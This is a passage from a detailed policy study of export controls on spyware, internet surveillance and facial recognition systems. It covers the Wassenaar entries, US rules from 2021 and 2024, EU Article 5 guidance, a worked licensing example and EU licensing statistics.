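There was some evidence of a chilling effect abroad. Maurer and Diamond (2015), in *Data, Interrupted*, report that Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because it was hard to get licences in time. At these contests the sponsor buys newly found flaws from the competitors and passes them to the makers to fix. After the withdrawal, Zerodium, a company that sells flaws to private clients including governments, offered to buy the contestants' discoveries instead. Maurer and Diamond caution that Hewlett-Packard may have been lobbying for looser rules, and that it went on sponsoring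 a similar event in Canada, which had adopted the Wassenaar wording unchanged.

Critics disagreed about whether the fault lay in the Wassenaar text or in the US interpretation of it, and both needed repair. Maurer and Diamond argue that the US draft went beyond the agreed entry, particularly by presuming that licenses would be denied and by leaving out exemptions for public and basic research. The EU's quieter experience supports their argument. But the EU also had complaints from independent researchers, and the control on know-how was ambiguous wherever it applied.

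### Renegotiation and the 2021 rule

On 1 March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the US government had asked Wassenaar to delete the control on know-how for developing intrusion software. The United States also wanted to discuss the wording on command and delivery tools. By then most members had put the entries into their own law, and they allowed only minor adjustments that year.

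The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to further changes in December 2017. The American rule in the Federal Register (2021) describes three significant ones. "Command and control" replaced looser wording about operating intrusion software and communicating with it, which might have covered programs that analysts use to study spyware. The control on know-how stayed, but it no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning exchanges with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. A new note excludes software that only delivers updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and the updated software is not itself spyware.

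That last condition comes closest to the difference between a security tester and a spy, which is that the tester has the owner's permission. Both evade defences and may copy data, so a definition based on technical behaviour cannot easily separate them. The 2013 definition did not mention permission, although its exclusion for software that tracks lost devices hinted at it.

The United States then took almost four more years to write its own rule, which it published in October 2021, brought into force on 7 March 2022 and finished revising that May. The listed items need a licence for most destinations, but a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes that requirement in many cases, depending on the country, the customer and the intended use.

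The exception is unavailable for countries under the strictest US restrictions and for most government customers in countries that Washington lists over national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. Private customers in the countries listed for national security or arms embargoes are also excluded, but banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there can still receive items under the spyware entry. Exporters may not use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will compromise a system without its owner's authorisation.

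Read literally, the permission test means that spyware for police always needs a licence, even if the police are German, because the suspect has not given permission. For a tool that the entry covers, the table compares the 2015 draft with the rule that replaced it.

| Transaction by a US exporter | 2015 draft | 2021 rule, as revised in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A private report to a German software maker on how to exploit a flaw in its product | Probably a licence | No licence, because the note on vulnerability disclosure applies |
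| A penetration testing tool sent to the exporter's own German office | Licence, with favourable review | No licence |
| The same tool sold to a private bank in a country under a US arms embargo | Licence, reviewed case by case | Usually no licence under this rule |
| A spyware console sold to German police | Licence, with denial presumed if the product can use unknown flaws | Licence, on a literal reading |
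| A spyware console sold to police in the embargoed country | Licence, with denial presumed on the same ground | Licence |

Lawyers and officials disagreed about how useful the exception would be. DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called it "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new spyware entries would qualify and only 50 would need an application. It expected 170 new applications a year across the whole rule, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. These estimates are weak evidence because they rest on assumed percentages of all American computer and telecoms service exports. They also leave out the time a company spends working out whether it qualifies.

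The bureau received only 12 comments on the new version. Some led to changes, which the bureau set out in the Federal Register (2022). Exporters had found the term "government end user" vague, so the bureau added a detailed list of examples. It also closed a loophole that would have let a company avoid the permission test by adding encryption to its product and using the older exception for encrypted goods.

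The bureau refused to drop the licence requirement for people acting on a listed government's behalf. One commenter had warned that companies would need to check a researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw. The bureau accepted that this would sometimes happen, but it did not want those governments to get the tools through intermediaries. Others complained that researchers share information about flaws for reasons other than fixing a specific flaw. The bureau thought most of that sharing already fell outside the control and promised further guidance.

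### The network surveillance entry

The entry on internet surveillance did not cause these disputes because it is so narrow. It applies only to systems that work on a "carrier class" network, such as a national internet backbone. To be covered, a system must analyse the content of traffic, extract selected content and data about it, and index what it extracts. It must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or email address, and to map the relationships of a person or group. Systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality are exempt.

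The entry covers only products that meet all of these conditions. Anderson examined brochures and patents and concluded that it would cover only a few specialised products, such as Amesys's EAGLE. The requirement to map relationships excluded most others. The entry would generally not cover deep packet inspection, which examines the content of data as it passes through a network, even though this technology was behind many of the scandals.

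The system that the Italian company Area planned for Syria shows the difficulty. Equipment from the French company Qosmos would have analysed the traffic, software from Utimaco would have stored the results, and Area's own MCR Studio would have found relationships among the people under surveillance. Anderson thought only MCR Studio was likely to need a licence. In its literature for another product, Utimaco suggested exporting data to IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook to map relationships, so a ministry could buy that function from a supplier of general investigation software instead.

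In its 2015 proposal, the bureau pointed out that US rules also prohibit exporting a part if the exporter intends someone to combine it with other parts into a listed system. That helps when the exporter knows the whole plan, as Area presumably did, but a company that sells one component through a reseller may not know it.

It is hard to say how many exports the network surveillance entry, 5A001.j, has covered. Governments in 17 EU countries reported issuing 317 licences between 2014 and early 2017, but that figure also includes licences for spyware and mobile interception. At least one sale came under the entry, since Denmark reportedly approved a network surveillance export to Qatar. The American bureau wrote in 2022 that it "does not expect 5A001.j to control a large number of products". Even so, several companies found the text complex, and one asked whether it covered ordinary software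 for detecting cyberattacks.

Anderson defends the entry's narrow scope. Network operators use deep packet inspection to store popular content closer to customers and to block attacks, including in countries with poor human rights records. A broad entry would have burdened sales of this equipment and helped competitors outside Wassenaar. This is a good reason to leave out general network equipment, but it doesn't justify leaving out a system that can search a whole country's messages by name just because it can't also map the senders' social connections. Germany evidently saw a gap, and in 2015 it added monitoring centres and data retention systems to its national list.

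### What the studies conclude

Legal and policy writers mostly criticize how governments handled the spyware entry, though not all of them reject having one. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, complain that governments agreed to the amendments without much public discussion. They argue that adding items to the list is politically easy because each state decides how to apply them. They compare the dispute with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which governments eventually relaxed under pressure from trade and technology.

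The comparison with encryption has limits. In 1998 the Wassenaar states used key length, a measure of encryption strength, to decide what to control. Nobody has a similar number for spyware, so the entry had to describe behaviour, and officials and researchers could read it very differently.

Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, focuses more on the limits of the controls than on their wording. The entries cover a very small part of the spyware market, companies can move to countries outside the arrangement, and members apply the text differently. For several years, the American dispute about cybersecurity overshadowed the original concern with human rights. Korzak concludes that governments should use several measures and collect better data on licences.

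Defenders reply that the entries changed how some companies behaved. Hacking Team publicly declared that it would comply, and the French company VUPEN, which sold software flaws, said it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. These statements do not prove that fewer abusive forces got spyware, because they came from the companies themselves and some other makers moved their operations abroad. Bromley offers another argument, that one European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being subject to controls. Its government would be more likely to support it if conditions in the buyer's country forced it to cancel a contract.

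Anderson's strongest argument for control is that professional surveillance systems depend on their suppliers. FinFisher sold support packages costing up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a contract for Oman included 45 paid days of work on network analysis, installation and training. A supplier this involved can see when a customer moves the equipment or starts using it differently. But the know-how control covers only development, so Anderson thought user training and after-sales support would fall outside it. A drafter who wants to control the services that keep a facial recognition system working would have to include them explicitly.

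### Lessons for the next entry

An entry works best when it describes what a tool does and who would normally buy it. The mobile interception entry did both, and its exclusions for operators and equipment makers left few lawful users to object. But a description of purpose can be hard to apply when a product serves several markets. Qosmos sold a lawful interception version of its traffic analysis device that appeared to differ little from the ordinary version, which it had already marketed for the same use. Anderson therefore advised officials to look at advertising, partnerships, customers and the product's position in the network as well as its specifications.

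Some rules about who the customer is fit better in national licensing rules than in the international text. The American exception treats a bank differently from a police force in the same country without changing the Wassenaar entry. Maurer proposed going further in 2016, requiring licences only for countries with systemic human rights violations and a simple notification elsewhere. Notification would give officials data on the market with little burden on exporters, but it would not stop a sale to a government whose record later worsens, as Georgia's did.

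Drafters should also test the wording against lawful uses before other governments agree to it. The United States asked security researchers for their views only after 41 states had settled the text, and it then needed all of them to agree to any change. A drafter could have found the main problems in an afternoon by applying the entry to a bug report, a penetration test and a call between two offices of the same company. For facial recognition, the test cases might include an airport, a search for a missing child and a university that shares its code with a foreign student.

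Precise wording has a drawback, as Maurer pointed out. It needs revising sooner as technology changes, while broad wording lasts longer but requires exporters to trust the officials who interpret it. The need for consensus favours wording that can last several years without revision.

The delays are long enough to affect what is worth listing. EU states applied the 2013 entries after about a year, and the United States after eight years and three months. On the same timetable, an entry agreed in December 2026 would take effect in Europe around the start of 2028 and in the United States in March 2035. A government that cannot wait can use its national list, as Germany did, but competitors in other countries could still sell.

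## Drafting a rule that covers facial recognition

In July 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding facial recognition to the American control list and requiring licences for a wide range of sales to foreign police. The European Union had added a catch-all for surveillance tools to its dual-use regulation in 2021, but left facial recognition off its control list. As of late 2026 only the European rule is in force, and it is doubtful whether it covers a system like the one on Rustaveli Avenue.

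### The American list entry

In its first inquiry, in 2020, BIS asked how it should control surveillance equipment. Eleven of the 22 replies advised against a list entry and preferred controls on uses and users. Exporters argued that surveillance products are widespread, so a broad entry would hurt American firms and a narrow one would soon be out of date. Other respondents described governments that use facial recognition to follow people and link their movements to records of their fingerprints, irises and DNA.

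BIS still proposed a rule, and its draft in the Federal Register (2024) would have added "facial recognition systems" to entry 3A981, alongside polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and electronic tags for prisoners. The related software entry, 3D980, would have covered programs specially designed to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition". That phrase probably needed editing, since it is unclear how anyone would match voices for facial recognition. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that exporters would need a licence for most countries.

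The draft excluded products that only detect a person or an object, as well as authentication and anything that lets an individual into a device or a building. A phone that checks its owner's face would have stayed uncontrolled, as would an office door that searches the faces of all the staff. Outside access control, BIS's draft covered identification but not verification, and an engineer can tell the two apart.

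In its introduction to the draft, BIS described the target as systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the entry itself omits those words and covers facial recognition systems of any kind. Read literally, it would apply to a home photo program that groups pictures by the people in them, and to software that a charity uses to search for a missing child. BIS expected the whole proposal to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. That is plausible for a rule limited to crowd scanners, but hard to believe for one that covers most software that searches for faces.

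The entry was narrower on hardware and would have covered components only if their makers had specially designed them for a facial recognition system. Ordinary cameras and graphics cards would have been exempt, which is sensible given how many other buyers they have. In practice, the control would have applied to the recognition software and complete systems.

BIS extended the comment deadline for its draft, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), from September to 15 October, and received 17 comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked BIS to move the reassuring language from the introduction into the entry. It also wanted an exemption for all safety and convenience features in cars, because some cars recognise the driver to adjust the seat, mirrors and radio rather than to control access. AUECO (2024), an association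 of university export control officers, also objected to the wording, pointing out that the draft never defined "facial recognition systems".

Ten rights groups thought the entry too narrow. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2024), they proposed controlling "remote biometric identification", meaning any tool that picks a person out of a larger group by face, eyes, gait, voice or another bodily trait. This would have stopped a police force from avoiding the rule by switching from face to gait recognition. The word "remote" also describes crowd scanning more closely than the draft's wording does, though BIS would have had to define it.

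### Licences for sales to foreign police

BIS also proposed a rule based on the buyer rather than the type of product. Exporters would have needed a licence to send any item on the US control list to a "foreign-security end user" in a country that was under a US arms embargo or a broader US embargo, or that the US designated as a sponsor of terrorism. The term covered bodies with "the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", including local police and ministries, and extended to prisons, forensic laboratories and private contractors that do the same work. Ambulance, fire and rescue services were exempt.

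The control list includes many ordinary computers and programs that can normally be exported to most countries without a licence. A police force in one of these countries would therefore probably have needed American approval for the three servers of gaming cards that can run face recognition for a city, even though chip thresholds do not cover such servers.

An exporter could also apply the rule without predicting how the buyer would use the item. It would have needed a licence if it had "knowledge" that the item was for such a body, and US rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. A company usually knows that it is selling to a police force, but it is much less likely to know that the police will use the product to find protesters. Under the draft, BIS, not the exporter, would have judged the risk of human rights abuse in each application, and presumed denial where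 it found the risk unacceptable.

The definition was weakest where it covered organisations that perform police functions, because one of those functions was monitoring. AUECO observed that shops, restaurants, libraries and universities all monitor people with cameras or by watching internet traffic. The draft also named data centres, including genetic ones. A cautious university might have applied for a licence before sending an experimental vaccine to a disease-tracking institute in China, and waited weeks or months for an answer. BIS could have fixed this by covering only contractors that worked for a police or security body.

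The country list also had a gap. Kyrgyzstan is not under a US arms embargo, but the rights groups reported that a police command centre there was expanding its use of facial recognition and that the country had agreed to share data with Russia. They asked BIS to include every country in its wider group of security concerns, as it had proposed to do for foreign intelligence agencies. Otherwise a supplier could have sold products to a country's police that it could not sell to the same country's intelligence service. Georgia was not under an embargo in 2024 either, so the rule would not have applied to its interior ministry during the protests.

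For unlisted products, BIS would have had to notify the exporter that it needed a licence. The draft also restricted what Americans could do for foreign police anywhere in the world, even if no American product was involved. But this restriction covered only police bodies that BIS had named on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. An American engineer could therefore have kept maintaining a foreign-made camera network until BIS named its operator.

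BIS never finalized any of this. SIPRI found no evidence by November 2025 that the government had approved the proposal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which summarizes the Commerce Department's 2025 rule-making agenda, lists as withdrawn a proposal to change which items are on the control list for crime-control reasons. This is probably the July 2024 draft, although the law firm gives no rule number. The firm's summary of a 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, mentions neither facial recognition nor foreign-security end users. The department still plans a rule on support for foreign military and intelligence services, and lists a control on telecommunications surveillance systems as a long-term project.

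### Article 5, phrase by phrase

Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821 applies to cyber-surveillance items that are not on the control list. The regulation defines these as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons ...".

The article can take effect in two ways. A licensing authority can tell an exporter that its product is, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and the exporter then needs a licence. An exporter that is itself aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. An exporter that only suspects such an intention doesn't have to notify the authority, and the authority can't intervene in a sale it hasn't heard of.

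The wording is hard enough to apply that the regulation itself called for guidance. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* appeared in October 2024.

The Council wrote that a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance only if that was the main purpose of its development, though it may have other uses. The definition excludes marketing, billing and network security tools. This protects most commercial software, but a vendor that sells the same face-matching program to police, stadiums and shops can also say that it designed a general product, and its brochures will probably support that claim.

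The word "covert" causes the most difficulty. The Council considers surveillance covert when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance", but people can see the cameras on a main street. In a 2024 commentary for SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta found it hard to see how a system fed by visible cameras could meet this test, even though many of the most worrying uses of facial recognition rely on such cameras.

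The guidelines do offer an argument on the other side, which is that surveillance in a public place can count as covert if someone uses the data for purposes the people filmed don't know about. A person who walks past a traffic camera in Tbilisi can expect it to record the traffic. She is less likely to expect that software will compare her face with her civil registry photograph and that a court will fine her two and a half months later. A determined authority could call the recognition covert even though the camera was in plain view, but it would still have to show that the developer had designed the software mainly for covert surveillance.

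CDT Europe, a digital rights group, objected to the test itself when the EU consulted on a draft of the guidelines. Visible cameras can frighten people away from a protest because people can see the cameras. The rights groups' letter to BIS described an English teacher, Yulia Zhivtsova, whom Russian police detained on a metro platform after matching her face with a picture from an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest was taking place on the day she was detained, but she had not planned to go. Knowing about the cameras would not have helped her unless she had stopped using the metro.

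BIS also rejected the distinction, writing in its 2024 draft that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's permission and systems that can work in secret. Cameras are now small enough to hide, and the same software can use pictures from either kind of system.

According to the Council, street cameras do not meet another part of the EU definition, because even high-resolution cameras film people in public and do not collect data "from information and telecommunication systems". Software that analyses images already stored in such a system can meet this condition. The Council therefore named facial and emotion recognition for stored video as possible cyber-surveillance items, depending on what their makers designed them for.

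It also wrote that cameras for watching the population are not covered on their own, because they need other technology such as AI to work as surveillance tools, but that "the entire system" could be. A company that sells a ministry cameras, recognition software and a control room together is therefore more likely to be covered than one that sells only the cameras. This gives buyers a reason to order the parts separately, as Georgia's ministry did. Exporters of components are supposed to consider whether their product could become part of an abusive system, but Article 5 applies only if the component itself meets the definition.

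Where the computing happens may matter too. A server that matches faces in recorded video is analysing data from an information system, while a camera with a recognition chip makes the templates itself from the scene in front of it. On a strict reading, the rule might not cover the camera, although the police would get the same list of names from both.

The guidelines define being "aware" as having "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". A possibility of misuse is not enough, nor is a theoretical risk that the exporter has not tied to the facts of the sale. The Council added that exporters may not stay passive and should study the buyer's record and look for warning signs, such as advertising that promotes covert use or reports that police have abused a similar product.

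CDT Europe saw a loophole here, because a company could accept a government's assurance that its purpose was legitimate and treat the risk as theoretical. The rule also gives companies a reason to ask few questions, since a thorough investigation is more likely to give them the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. The American draft avoided much of this problem by requiring exporters to establish only who the buyer was.

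The intended use must also be serious enough. The EU's definition of internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention and other major violations of human rights. A fine of 5,000 lari resembles none of these, but the Council lists freedom of assembly among the rights at stake and says that systematic or widespread violations usually count as serious. An authority could therefore more easily treat thousands of fines against peaceful protesters as repression than a single fine. It would help if the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe had already condemned the fines, though the guidelines do not require this.

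Bromley and Maletta reported in October 2024 that authorities and exporters had made little use of Article 5, probably because exporters did not know how to apply it. Companies commenting on the 2023 draft of the guidelines had asked for concrete examples. The final version has none of the case studies they wanted, so a maker of police video software must still work out from the definition whether Article 5 covers its product.

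### How "biometrics" dropped out

When the European Commission began revising the EU dual-use regulation in 2016, it proposed including "biometrics" in the definition of cyber-surveillance. SIPRI writes that this would have created a way to bring facial recognition under the regulation's controls. Industry and member states worried about the effect on European companies, and the final text of 2021 left the word out of the definition.

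Recital 8, in the regulation's preamble, still describes risky items as ones that analyse data from information systems, "including biometrics data". A recital can guide how a law is interpreted, but it can't add a product to the definition. An official who wants to control software that searches recorded faces can cite the recital, but a company can reply that lawmakers considered naming biometrics in the binding text and decided against it.

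Restoring the word would help only if lawmakers also changed the test of covertness. Otherwise the rule would still cover a biometric product only if it was specially designed for surveillance that people cannot expect.

### Controls on simple goods and narrow AI

Facial recognition would not be the first cheap, widely available product to come under a human rights control. According to SIPRI, the United States has listed crime-control items since the 1970s, although the multilateral regimes do not list them. BIS's 2020 inquiry mentioned police helmets, fingerprint readers, voice print systems, and fingerprint powders and inks. Police can get fingerprint powder almost anywhere, so the control can't do much to keep it from an abusive force. It makes more sense as a way to keep American firms from supplying that force.

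Fingerprint matching is the closest precedent because, like facial recognition, it can unlock a phone or search a police archive. According to the National Law Review, the 2024 exclusions for facial recognition followed long-standing ones for fingerprints. Fingerprint sensors became standard on phones while police systems remained on the list. This is good evidence that a licensing authority can separate access control from identification without stopping the consumer trade.

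The EU also controls exports of simple goods on human rights grounds. Its regulation on torture goods, first adopted in 2005, bans exports of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric shock belts. Some goods that also have legitimate uses need a licence, including certain pepper sprays and the anaesthetics that prisons have used in lethal injections.

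A rule on surveillance AI could borrow this division. Most facial recognition would need a licence. Software that sorts pedestrians by ethnicity could be banned, since it is hard to think of a legitimate police use for it. BIS listed guesses about ethnicity and religion among the dangers of facial recognition, but its 2024 entry might not have covered software that made such guesses without matching a face to a name.

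The United States has also restricted exports of a narrow AI product. In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing satellite images to any country except Canada. The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, to find objects in the images. It applied only if the software also let users mark examples on screen, adjust them for scale, colour and rotation, and use the trained network to find similar objects.

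An engineer could check each of these features, so few ordinary products would have met the description by accident. But software had to have all of them to be covered, as with the spyware-era entry on internet surveillance, so a developer could avoid the rule by leaving one out or using another type of network. Other types of image model spread quickly from 2020 onwards. BIS had at least put the software in a temporary category that expires unless the bureau renews it, which forces officials to look at the wording again. A face recognition entry that described a particular model would become outdated just as fast. Describing the task is safer, because police will still want to find a face in a crowd when the models have changed.

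### Six exports under the two rules

The table applies the wording of the 2024 American entry and of Article 5 to six products. The American results are for exports to countries for which the US requires a crime-control licence. The Article 5 results show only whether each product fits the definition. The EU would also need evidence of an abusive purpose before requiring a licence.

| Export | US list entry, 2024 draft | Article 5 definition |
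|---|---|---|
| Face unlocking for phones | No licence, because it controls access to a personal device | Does not fit; the owner knows about the scan |
| Airport gate that compares a traveller with a passport | Probably no licence; a gate that searches a list of passengers is harder to classify | Does not fit; the traveller stands in front of the camera |
| Police crowd scanner with visible cameras | Licence | Doubtful; a complete system with AI has the best chance of fitting |
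| Software that searches stored police video for faces | Licence | May fit, if its makers mainly designed it for covert surveillance |
| Shop analytics | No licence for counting visitors; licence if it looks for known shoplifters | Does not fit, as a commercial tool |
| Open-source face recognition library | The wording fits, but published code is generally exempt | Hard to describe as designed for covert surveillance, and generally exempt as well |

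The American entry gets the two police products right. Its main mistake is to treat the shop's watchlist of thieves like a police watchlist of dissidents. Requiring a licence for the shop's system would take up sellers' time and do little to protect human rights, unless the shop passed its alerts to the police.

The draft also misses some police tools. It would not have covered a program that finds every "man carrying a red flag" in a night of recordings, because the program only detects people and objects. An officer could use the program to pick out protesters and then identify them by hand.

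Article 5 rarely covers a product by mistake, because it requires both a design test and evidence of abuse. But it may miss the crowd scanner, which is the product most people have in mind when they ask for a control. It is best suited to software for stored video, which matters because Georgian courts fined people on the basis of recordings. A seller of such software can weaken the case for controlling it by pointing to customers that use the same program to find shoplifters or lost children.

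The foreign-security rule would have sorted the same six exports by buyer alone. Police in an embargoed country would have needed a licence even for listed phones that unlock with a face, but police in Georgia could have bought a crowd scanner without one unless the new list entry was also in force. Each part of the draft therefore covered exports that the other missed, so withdrawing both left a larger gap than withdrawing either one would have.

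A better list entry would put BIS's stated target into the binding text. It could cover systems and software specially designed to identify people in images of public places, without their cooperation, by searching a collection. That wording would cover crowd scanners and software for stored police video, whether or not the cameras were visible, but not phones, passport gates or home photo albums. Covering programs that search by clothing or gait would require a broader phrase, such as "identify or track".

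The shop's watchlist would still need a licence under this wording. Drafters could exempt it by limiting the entry to buyers with police powers and their contractors, which would also exempt the stadium and the railway company. They would then have to address shops whose systems send alerts to a police control room. Ending the exemption when the supplier connects the two would handle that case, because the supplier's engineers usually make the connection and would know about it.

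## Deciding export licence applications

An invented example helps explain the EU's procedure for deciding on individual sales. Suppose a company in an EU country wants to sell face search software to the police of a city of 1.5 million people outside the EU. The software would search recordings from the city's existing cameras for a given face. For €2 million, the police would get accounts for 50 officers, installation and three years of updates. They say they will use the software to investigate serious crime and find missing people, but their tender also asks for a link to the national identity register and a function that lists the public events a person has attended. Over the past year, the city's courts have fined 600 people for blocking roads during marches, and a UN human rights body has criticised the fines.

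### What the exporter checks

Exporters make the first checks themselves. In its guidelines on Article 5, the Council of the European Union encourages them to ask whether the product meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, whether a foreign buyer could misuse it, who else is involved in the sale, and what to do about any danger they find, which may mean dropping the sale.

The Council also listed red flags, which are unusual features of a sale that suggest the wrong use or buyer. Some concern the product, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, or unlawful use of the product itself against an EU country or citizen. Another is a sale that would help set up a kind of system known for abuse. This flag should be obvious to the face search company, since police in Georgia and Moscow have used such software against protesters.

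Other red flags concern the buyer, such as obvious ties to a government with a record of repression, membership of an armed force that has fought in a conflict involving repression, and earlier exports of surveillance tools to countries that misused them. An exporter can check all of these without asking whether a judge must approve a search, how long the police keep the results, or whether a defendant can challenge a match. When the buyer is a city police force, those questions matter more than whether it has resold surveillance equipment.

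If the company only suspects that the police will search for marchers, its duty depends on where it is based. Under the EU-wide rule, it must notify the authority only if it knows of an intended abuse, but states may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. Nine states had adopted such a rule by May 2026, according to *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026): Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium had adopted it in part, and Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland had not. Fifteen states have a similar rule for weapons programmes and military uses, so six of them, including Austria and Finland, demand more of a company that suspects a weapons programme than of one that suspects repression.

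The German licensing authority, BAFA, warns companies in a leaflet that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a study of EU surveillance exports, quotes the leaflet's summary that "passivity does not protect". The study also criticises the arrangement for relying on companies to report risks when doing so may cost them a sale.

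### How the authority judges the risk

The authority first has to decide whether the sale needs a licence. It can require one if the software "may be" intended for repression, so it needs less certainty than the company does. If it reads only the product sheet, it sees the words "video analytics", checks the control list and tells the company that it may go ahead, and the sale never appears in the licensing statistics. A careful authority also reads the tender, notices the request for lists of events attended and tells the company to apply.

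Face search software is not on the control list, so the careful authority must also show that its makers designed it mainly for covert surveillance. The attendance function is evidence of this, because hardly any commercial customer would pay for it. States and the Commission discuss such products case by case in a Surveillance Technology Expert Group, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

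If both authorities open a file, they next have to look at the buyer. The police have signed an end-use statement promising to use the software only against crime. A careful official asks which offences count as crime, because blocking a road may be one, which would let the police search for marchers without breaking their promise. The official also asks which unit will hold the 50 accounts and why it needs the identity register. Searching for suspects and missing people would take only a watchlist of a few thousand photographs. A link to the register makes sense only if the police want to identify people they don't yet know.

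The authority then considers the record of the police and the country. The Common Position of 2008, the EU's binding rules on arms exports, requires authorities to refuse weapons exports when there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. Article 15 of the dual-use regulation only requires them to "take into account all relevant considerations", including those in the Common Position. However, the Common Position also applies its criteria to listed dual-use items if the buyer is probably an army or an internal security force. There is therefore a good argument that an authority must refuse to license an interception system for police if the risk is clear, while for unlisted face search software it may only have to weigh the risk. Human Rights Watch considers a duty to weigh the risk too weak to prevent harmful exports.

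The word "clear" also leaves room for judgement. A careless authority may look for proof that these police will use this product against protesters, which nobody can supply before the sale. It finds that the country is under no arms embargo and looks no further. A careful authority starts with the current and past record of the police, as the EU's guide to the Common Position advises, and then considers the country's record. The Common Position calls for special caution if UN or European bodies have documented serious violations. The authority would also ask its embassy and local lawyers how the courts identified the 600 people they fined. If the police had picked them out of video by hand, the software would let the police do that faster.

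The official should also check whether another EU state has already refused the sale, because a company refused a licence in one state can try again through a subsidiary in another. Authorities can see one another's refusals and consult the state that refused an essentially identical transaction.

### Conditions and the decision

A careless authority grants the licence on condition that the police respect human rights. Nobody can check whether the police meet this condition, because it doesn't specify what they may do with the software or what they must record.

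A careful authority would write conditions that an inspector could test. The company would have to remove the register link and the attendance function before delivery. The software would require a case number and an offence from an agreed list for each search, and would log every search. The licence would last one year, and the company could supply updates only after the authority had seen the logs. If officers normally ran 20 searches a day but ran 900 in the two days after a march, the authority would have a reason to stop the updates.

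Even good conditions can fail. A foreign ministry may refuse to admit inspectors or hand over police logs, and officers can copy photographs out of the system and run the searches with a free model. Conditions work best when the main danger is that the software will reach someone other than the approved buyer. Here the danger is the buyer's own routine work, since the courts already fine marchers and the police have asked for a tool that lists who attended. A careful authority therefore refuses the licence and records the refusal so that other EU states can see it. It might grant a licence with the conditions above for a city that has no such fines and where a judge approves searches.

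The police might still buy from a supplier outside the EU, but that does not reduce the risk of repression. An official may reasonably consider this possibility when estimating what a refusal will achieve, but not when judging how the police will use the software.

### What the EU figures show

Both authorities would have complete files, with an end-use statement and a country assessment, and each would report one application and one decision to Brussels. An outsider could see from the published statistics that one authority had refused a licence, but not whether the other had looked at anything beyond the end-use statement.

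In 2024, EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. The European Commission reports that they granted 293 licences and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 4%. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, or about 6%. The fall is too small to prove that officials have become more lenient. Member states refuse surveillance exports a little more often than other dual-use exports, for which they issued 18,549 individual licences and 487 refusals in 2024, a refusal rate of under 3%.

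A refusal rate of 4% could mean that officials approve almost everything, or that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal or withdraw after an informal warning. Destinations also matter because some exports go to police forces in democracies, and the EU requires licences for moving certain surveillance items even between its own members. If only 60 of the 306 decisions concerned abusive governments and all 13 refusals were among them, the refusal rate for those governments would be 22%. The published totals would be the same if officials had refused none of those 60.

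The totals are also incomplete, because the Commission received surveillance data from only 14 states for each of 2022 and 2023, and a state may leave out information it considers secret. Decisions in one year may concern applications from the year before, and a company that received a licence may never have shipped anything. The totals also count a single phone interceptor the same as a monitoring centre for a whole country.

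Few if any of the applications concerned facial recognition. In 2024, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for software that analyses intercepted communications and 18 for items connected with intrusion software. Mulassano reports in *Dual-use goods*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, that none were for forensic or investigative tools, so the remaining 23 applications (7%) must be for internet surveillance systems, other listed items or unlisted items. An Article 5 case would be in the unlisted group, but states report all unlisted products under a single heading, so even an exact count of them would not show how many involved facial recognition. Neither the Commission's annual report nor the studies by Human Rights Watch identify a single licence for facial recognition.

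Authorities regularly issue licences under the older catch-alls. The European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026) lists 161 licences for unlisted items in 2024, with 48 in Czechia, 22 in Latvia and none in Germany. These probably concerned weapons and military uses, because the Commission counts surveillance items separately. So at least some authorities will stop an unlisted product and require an application. Bromley and Maletta found in 2024 that authorities had used the surveillance catch-all much less.

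### What Human Rights Watch found

Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch sought the details behind the totals by asking the licensing authorities of all 27 states, and the Commission, for the data that states submit for the annual report. When authorities refused, it generally used every appeal available.

Seven states supplied data: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Six others and two Belgian regions replied that they had reported no surveillance exports in the past five years. France did not answer. Most of the rest refused, including Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. The Netherlands also refused, although its ministry publishes a version of the same data online. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities had asked the Commission how to respond and copied its suggested wording almost exactly.

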